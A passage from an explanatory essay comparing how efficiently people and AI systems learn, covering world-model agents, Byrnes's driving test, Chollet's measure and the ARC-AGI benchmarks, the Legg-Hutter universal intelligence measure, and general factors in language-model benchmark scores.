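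Nobody has published the real proportion for a driving network, and the constants for driving may be quite different. Treating a synapse as one parameter is also a guess. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a single cortical neuron in detail took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that a count of synapses could understate the brain's capacity. But much of that detail may do nothing useful. Size could thus plausibly explain a good part of the driving gap, but not the inefficiency of language models, which run in data centres without such a tight limit on size.

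### Practising inside a model of the world

Someone learning to drive can predict what would happen if they steered off a bridge without having to try it. LeCun and Manyika discuss how a machine could acquire this foresight from a world model, which learns to predict the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. By applying the model repeatedly, a program can compare several courses of action before trying any of them. A program without a world model has to try actions for real and adjust according to the rewards.

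*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns this way from very little real experience. One network turns the screen of a video game into a compact list of numbers, called the state. Another predicts the next state and the reward for each action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates a state's value, the total future reward to expect from it. Before each move, the system simulates several sequences of actions and runs more simulations of the ones that look best.

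Suppose one simulated sequence has three moves, with predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and ends in a state with an estimated value of 10. If each step into the future reduces the worth of a reward by a tenth, the sequence is worth

0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.19

The system trains the value network to match the average of these estimates, and trains the network that suggests actions to match the outcome of the search. It also repeats these calculations for situations from earlier play, using its latest networks, so it can learn from the same minute of play many times. Early in training, when the world model is unreliable, the system relies more on the rewards it actually received.

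Wang and colleagues tested the system on 26 Atari games from scratch, with about two hours of play for each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of human players. The system's mean was 2.43 and its median 1.29. The median is more informative because three games, *Breakout*, *Demon Attack* and *Asterix*, account for about half of the mean.

The system beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but in some of the others it hardly learned anything. It scored about 100 in *Private Eye*, where people scored nearly 70,000, and 0 in *Freeway*, the same as random play. Many of the games it played worst offer few rewards until the player has explored for a long time or carried out a long series of steps. Human players can often guess where to go, as they did when they saw a key and a door in Dubey's game.

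These results weaken the claim that machines always need far more experience than people. Without the prior experience people get in childhood, the system matched or exceeded human scores in most of the games after an afternoon of play. But it learned each game separately, and Atari games are far simpler than a real street.

### Diamonds without playing

Minecraft is a harder test. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground in a randomly generated world. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples. Every trained copy found one within 100 million steps of play, about 4,000 times as many as an experienced player needs.

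Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a system called Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, together with their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict how the picture changes after each action, then to imitate the players and predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised by trial and reward inside its own simulation.

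A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks in the simulation, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator tested. The simulation's main weakness was its short memory of 9.6 seconds.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 games of real Minecraft, each an hour long. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for mining diamonds, in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI agent that learned only by imitating 270,000 hours of video seldom got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 did much better with about a hundredth of the data, but it remains far below an experienced player. The researchers also guided it through the intermediate steps with a fixed sequence of tasks.

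Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of the teenager, who has watched traffic from the passenger seat for years but has driven for only a few hours. Hafner and colleagues trained the simulator on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. By two measures of picture accuracy, it gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action. With only 10 hours of actions, it gained 53% and 75%. Most of what it learned about the game evidently came from video without the actions. The experiment measured how well the simulator predicted the effects of actions, not whether an agent trained inside it could find a diamond.

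### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects to treating such systems as evidence that machines learn from as little experience as people. His example is AlphaZero, which trained on about 40 million games of self-play. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could play the rest inside its own model, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still want to know about the 40 million games.

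He also points out that people who replay events or plan moves in their heads pay less attention to their surroundings. An hour spent playing chess in one's head largely replaces an hour of other experience. EfficientZero V2 has no such restriction. In tests of simulated robot control, it simulated 32 states each time it planned an action and ran more simulations to learn from old experience. If those states counted as practice, its advantage in sample efficiency would be much smaller.

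The brain may also simulate events unconsciously and much faster than they happen. Brain recordings show that patterns of activity from recent experience recur during rest and sleep. If people rehearse on a large scale without noticing, counting only the machine's simulations is unfair. Byrnes finds rehearsal on that scale implausible, and nobody has measured how much such rehearsal contributes to a skill like driving.

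Which count is right depends on the purpose. A robotics firm that breaks a machine with every failed attempt cares about the number of real attempts, because simulated ones cost much less. Someone asking whether the brain has a better learning method needs to count simulated practice too, because it makes up most of the machine's practice. Counted that way, world models show that computation can replace real experience, but not that machines learn as much as people do from each hour of practice.

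### A test with equal experience

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice (his figure) with Waymo's entire training. For a fair comparison, he proposes giving one generic learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience (exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books), followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. The test is whether it could then drive as well as a person.

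Byrnes says that no existing algorithm could. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it already, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The absence of a working example is reasonable evidence but not proof, since the trained network might be too big for a car's computer, or the training might cost more than anyone will pay. Byrnes rejects both explanations.

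He predicts that today's systems would not pass even if they were made larger or given a richer childhood. He thinks a different algorithm would pass, and he expects it to need surprisingly little computing. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch. Patel also thinks scaling up current language models cannot close the gap.

Those who attribute most of the gap to unfair comparison predict gradual progress instead. As networks grow, learn from more video and practise inside better world models, they should need fewer hours of real driving, though more computing for each hour. One critic of Byrnes gives a 60% chance that something like a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Even if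 he is right, such a system would not pass Byrnes's test, because two years at 15 hours a day is about 11,000 hours, some 365 times the practice Byrnes allows. The critic also agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

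## How quickly people and machines learn a new task

A system that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager might still be unable to learn anything else. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, could learn only Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, but it could not play chess. Its networks took in a 19-by-19 board of black and white stones and output where to place the next stone, so they could not represent chess pieces. DeepMind had trained it on about 30 million positions from human games and then on games against itself.

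### From one game to many tasks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone. For each game, it started with a network of random parameters, played against itself, and adjusted the parameters so that the network got better at predicting the winner and the moves that a search of possible continuations would favour. But each trained network, like AlphaGo, could play only the game it was trained on, so DeepMind had to train a separate network from scratch for each game.

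With language models, a single network came to do many tasks. Developers first train these models only to predict the next token, but text contains examples of almost everything people do with words. Predicting what follows "The French for 'cheese' is" requires some knowledge of French, and predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a model that can add. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text from web pages, yet found in 2019 that it would produce a rough summary of an article when given the article followed by "TL;DR:", because people on the web often put a summary after those letters. A year later, the much larger GPT-3 could translate or do simple arithmetic after a few examples in its input. Developers have since trained models further to follow instructions and to solve problems by trial and reward, so the breadth of current models no longer comes from text prediction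 alone. Because the web contains records of many chess games, some models can also play chess, though usually far worse than AlphaZero.

This history suggests that finding patterns does not make a system narrow. Generative recommenders work much like language models, but they can only rank items, while a language model can draft a contract. Most of this difference comes from the data, which is clicks for recommenders and text for language models. The class of rules a system can learn also matters, since matrix factorisation could not learn to translate however much text it was trained on.

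But a model can do many different tasks simply because it has practised something similar to each of them, and it may still be slow to learn a new one.

### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

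intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The calculation starts from a required level of skill at each task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its training examples. It is 0 if the test repeats those examples and close to 1 if they barely help. Priors are how much of the solution the system started with, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Chollet's full formula also weights tasks by their importance and allows for different courses of training.

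Suppose two programs learn two card games, and the required skill is winning 60% of games against a club player.

| | Final win rate | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, whist | 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Program A, rummy | 85% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program B, whist | 70% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.50 |
| Program B, rummy | 65% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

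Program A wins more games, but its average ratio is 0.175 and B's is 1.25, so B is about seven times as intelligent by this measure. A practised so much that few hands were new to it. B saw few hands and had to work out how to play the rest. But the result depends on the required skill. If it were 80%, B would never reach it and would score zero.

Chollet's measure is close to sample efficiency, averaged over many tasks and corrected for what the learner already knew. It doesn't count computation, so B's score would be the same if B thought for a week before each card. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because Chollet defined its terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. He therefore designed a test in which everyone needs the same few priors and sees the same few examples.

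### Puzzles, then games

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the test under the name ARC-AGI. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one task, the first grids contain irregular green outlines on a black background. The second grids are identical except that every area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The area inside an outline with a gap stays black.

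Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. Chollet designed the tasks to require only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object, counting, and the difference between inside and outside.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every task. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025 with the same format. Between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each of its tasks, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that someone solved each task, and one person taking the whole test could score much lower.

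*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games. A machine receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to experiment to learn what the actions do, what is dangerous and what completes a level, then use that knowledge on later, harder levels.

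People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how ARC Prize scores machines against them:

score for a level = (human actions / machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score, and later levels carry more weight. A machine that finished every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%. A score near zero, however, would mean that the machine failed most levels. ARC Prize planned to stop a machine after five times the human number of actions, and under that limit each completed level scores at least 4%. A machine with a total of 0.5% could therefore have completed at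 most about an eighth of the levels, by weight.

### The scores over time

Machines took years to do well on the first version. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. On the second version, the best model in a mid-2025 comparison by ARC Prize scored only 8.6%, and the best entry in that year's public contest, which drew 1,455 teams, reached 24%.

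Scores on all three versions rose quickly in 2026:

| Date of ARC-AGI-3 result | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The 0.50% for the best model at launch comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Decoder's launch report gave Opus 4.6 only 0.25% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37%. Both reports put the best model below 1%, and a change in the human baseline may explain the difference between them. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize was using an easier standard, the median number of actions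 among players who completed a level. Because the formula squares the ratio, a baseline with 41% more actions doubles a machine's score.

Astra's 62.7% could mean that it finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it finished 63% of the levels efficiently and none of the others. The second is probably closer to the truth. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

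### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes each screen of a game to the model and passes the model's choice back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises older material when the conversation gets long.

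Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize set, but on the second harness it was 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

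Sol's own score had already shown the effect. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed a threefold gain from retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, which is fivefold. The 38.3% is probably for the public games, where Sol had scored 13.3%, because that would make the gain about threefold. If so, it is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from games that developers could not see.

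Chollet accepts general memory settings that any customer can turn on, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. A test with Duke University illustrates why. With a harness that people had designed by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the intelligence behind the high score came from the harness's designers. Zeng and colleagues built a less specific harness, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and plan with it. They report a score of 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score.

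The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. This matters less now that other companies' models have done almost as well. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The list gives no harness for these scores, but it has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so they should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

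Many other models still fail. A preview of Mercury 3, from the company Inception, scored 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, but only 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. Some models are evidently much better at inferring a rule from prepared examples than at finding out what to look at.

### Fewer actions than people

When Chollet and his colleagues launched ARC-AGI-3, they expected machines to need far more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it was more sample-efficient than most of the people who completed the same levels. The people were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

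Judging by its notes, Astra managed this by inventing a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they affected each other and what to do next. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. With such a model of the game, Astra could reason through moves before making any. In a separate test where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze in the game tu93, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. People had neither a notepad nor a computer, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's in that test.

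The count of actions favours machines in another way. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish but little reason to save key presses. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working it out. The benchmark did not count Astra's reasoning, but that reasoning was expensive. Since 25 of the 135 games are public, the 99.9% run covered at most 110 games, so it cost at least $170 per game. People cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

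### Do the scores measure learning?

The core knowledge that ARC relies on is human knowledge. Human vision automatically groups cells into shapes, so a person can see immediately that an outline is closed. A language model may receive the same picture as 4,096 numbers representing colours. Masking familiar visual cues made people many times slower at a video game, so a test that keeps such cues gives people an advantage. If human intelligence is specialised, as Yann LeCun maintains, a low score might only mean that a learner's priors suit other problems.

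Chollet's formula could in principle correct for this by dividing by priors, but an ARC score can't, because it is calculated as if everyone starts with the same priors. Poor perception does not explain the low scores at launch very well, though. In the Duke test, Opus 4.6 read the screen well enough to score 97.1% once people had supplied a strategy. Several machines also now complete nearly all of the games, however much the games favour human vision.

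Practice on similar tasks is a more serious worry. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still create thousands of similar games for it to practise on. In Chollet's terms, such practice adds to the priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

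The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, and found that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is weak evidence, and results for Opus 5 may not apply to Astra or later models.

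A system that can master a new game in fewer actions than most people has learned something more general than AlphaZero's chess network did, even if its developers trained it on thousands of similar games. It is hard to say how much more general without knowing what it was trained on. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is generally intelligent. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

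### What remains after the game

Astra's parameters do not change while it plays. It learns in context, so everything it learns about a game is in its input and the reasoning carried forward with it. If someone starts the same game on another day without that record, Astra has to work out the rules again. A person who played on Monday will probably still know on Friday that the guards are dangerous, and may be a little quicker at the next maze game too.

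A developer can make a model's learning last by training it on the new material, which changes its parameters. This is expensive to do repeatedly, and new training can damage old skills. A developer can also save what the model has learned as text and return the relevant parts to its input when needed. The model's parameters stay the same, but the model and its notes together can improve.

Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tried the second approach on 72 videos about chess openings. Their system writes questions about each video and keeps those that the video answers but the model gets wrong without it. It then writes a sort of textbook, tests the model with access to it, and revises the chapters that led to wrong answers. It keeps a revision only if the model then answers more of the questions correctly. When the model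 uses the book later, it reads the table of contents and then the chapters it picks.

On test questions, the book improved models' scores by up to 91%, enough to raise a score of 30% to 57%. Scores kept improving as the system processed more videos. In games, a model with the book had a better position after the opening than the same model without it 69% of the time, according to the chess program Stockfish. Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on software tutorials, where it answered 49.7% of new questions correctly, 10.9 percentage points more than the best rival method.

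AlphaGo could not have used a chess book. But openings are the part of chess that a book can teach best, and a good position after ten moves doesn't guarantee a win. Players also develop a feel for unclear positions through practice, which may be harder to write down. The experiment compares a model with and without the book, so it doesn't show how much a person would have learned from the same videos.

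People also decide what to learn. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses one of six potions and then tries a sequence of two or four ingredients. The correct recipes never change, and some of the harder ones build on easier ones. Afterwards, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes can be inferred from the others. The 175 human players got no extra pay for learning any recipe.

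People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, in ways that varied from person to person. Molinaro and colleagues also ran five models 50 times each, with all earlier turns included in the input. Most either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model behaved similarly. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the university students in the original experiment would, helped only a little.

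Repeating a known recipe is reasonable if the player wants to brew as many potions as possible, but the player learns nothing about the other five. The main models dated from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models may explore more. But the newer GPT-5.4 did play the same on-screen version as the people, and the researchers reached the same conclusion about it. ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal this weakness, because a player in that test who repeats what already works never gets past the first level.

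## Formal measures that rank all agents on one scale

Some language models can now learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people need, but others explored a potion-brewing game less thoroughly than people did. Researchers have not agreed on how to combine such results into one judgement of which kind of learner is more intelligent overall. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six definitions that might cover both people and machines: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, efficient learning (Chollet's choice) and prediction. Chen prefers a definition that combines prediction with the ability to benefit from it. The definition based on reward has the best-known formula.

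### Reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

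In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing "two" earns 25. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" is right in 64% of rounds and "one" in only 32%, so an intelligent agent would notice the bias and switch to "two".

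Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which they describe as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer program could produce.
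- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. They include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. The same principle makes 10 the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test. The weights are in effect a prior about what the world is like, and agents that share this prior score well.

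Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess. They argue that a crude program would score higher if it recorded which action had brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeated that action. Such a program could exploit at least some pattern in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning programs might score nearly as well.

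The measure covers every environment, so an agent scores higher if it does well in a wide range of them. Sample efficiency also raises the score, because an agent that takes a long time to learn misses some of the limited reward. Like Chollet's measure, this one doesn't count how much computation the agent uses.

### Why nobody can calculate it

Like Chollet's measure, this one depends on the length of a shortest program. No general method can find that program, because ruling out every shorter one requires knowing which of them run forever, and no method can always determine this. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they produce and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) take up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that building a practical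 test from the definition is not straightforward.

Even an exact score would barely measure most of what people use intelligence for. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about as much information as twelve typed characters. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or roughly 10^(−301), to an agent's score.

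Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection has some force. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to learn, but that doesn't mean success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complicated one.

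### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two, but even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the weights given to environments can distort agents' scores. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

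Leike and Hutter prove that for any program, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts it as close as one likes to the top of the scale. Another choice can put AIXI near the bottom. AIXI is a hypothetical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a given set of weights, so it comes first on the scale that uses those weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

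Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter used machines that are far from simple, and they agree that such machines are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve this, because the standard machine must itself be chosen.

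### When the weights decide the ranking

A ranking can change without such extreme weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.6 in both. A is a specialist and B is an all-rounder. With only these two environments, and weights scaled to add up to 1, the results are:

| Length of the first environment's program | Weights | A's score | B's score |
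|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the second's | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One bit shorter | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Two bits shorter | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If w is the first environment's weight, A's score is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which equals B's score of 0.6 when w is 4/7 (about 0.57). A leads only when w is above this value, so a new reference machine that shortens one program by one bit is enough to reverse the order.

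If one agent scores higher than another in every environment, it ranks higher under any positive weights, so the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. This is called dominance. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. They take the first point at which two agents act differently and construct an environment that gives one of them full reward from then on and the other nothing.

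Nobody would put such an environment in an intelligence test, so one agent can still dominate another on the tasks people care about. A current language model probably beats GPT-2 on every exam anyone would give it. But people and current machines each do better on some tasks that matter, so comparing them overall requires weighting the tasks.

### How psychologists extract g

Psychologists take their weights from test results instead of choosing them in advance. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this with a single underlying variable, which he called g, for general intelligence.

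Factor analysis extracts g from the correlations between tests. In the simplest version, each person's score on a test is a multiple of their g, plus something specific to that test. When scores and g are put on a standard scale, the multiple is the test's loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, each loading is 0.7, and g accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in each test. Loadings differ between tests in practice, and a person's g score is estimated from all the tests, with more weight on those with high loadings.

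Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variation due to the general factor, g, at 40% to 50%. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, g factors derived from different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and g predicts education, job performance and health.

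None of this proves that g is a single capacity in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This matches the human figure without any general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is disputed.

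### Why a g score does not measure generality

A person's g score does not show how evenly they perform across tests. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents on five tests. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. The other scores 1 on four tests and 0 on the remaining one. Both average 0.80, but only the first can do all five.

The strength of the g factor doesn't describe an individual either, because it comes from differences between the members of a group. If everyone in a group got a perfect score on every test, there would be no differences to analyse and no g, although each person would be as general as the tests could show. Learning to talk is an impressive feat, but nearly every child does it, so it contributes little to differences in g.

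The factor also depends on who is in the group. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to read well, but adding pocket calculators to the group would weaken that correlation, because they excel at arithmetic and cannot read.

### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, clearly more than in people. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

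Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the factor is so strong. The tests had a median of 300 questions, which made the scores more reliable than human ones, and models don't get tired. However, the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human test because none of them measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

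Other studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 popular benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, because many of them measure much the same thing. A smaller study of 29 models, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These factors were still correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

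Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Its percentages tend to be higher than those of factor analysis, because it doesn't set aside what is specific to each test. (With four tests that all correlate at 0.49, it gives 62% instead of 49%.) For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. On four of those benchmarks, he also analysed the models period by period:

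| Models released | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer sees signs that abilities are becoming more specialised, but says the samples are too small to confirm this. When he added the models one at a time to a single growing sample, the first component's share on the same four benchmarks fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

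After he removed the first component from all five benchmarks, the leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average. The first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and five such scores have an average correlation of about −1/4. It is more informative that competition mathematics went together with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

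### Epoch's index

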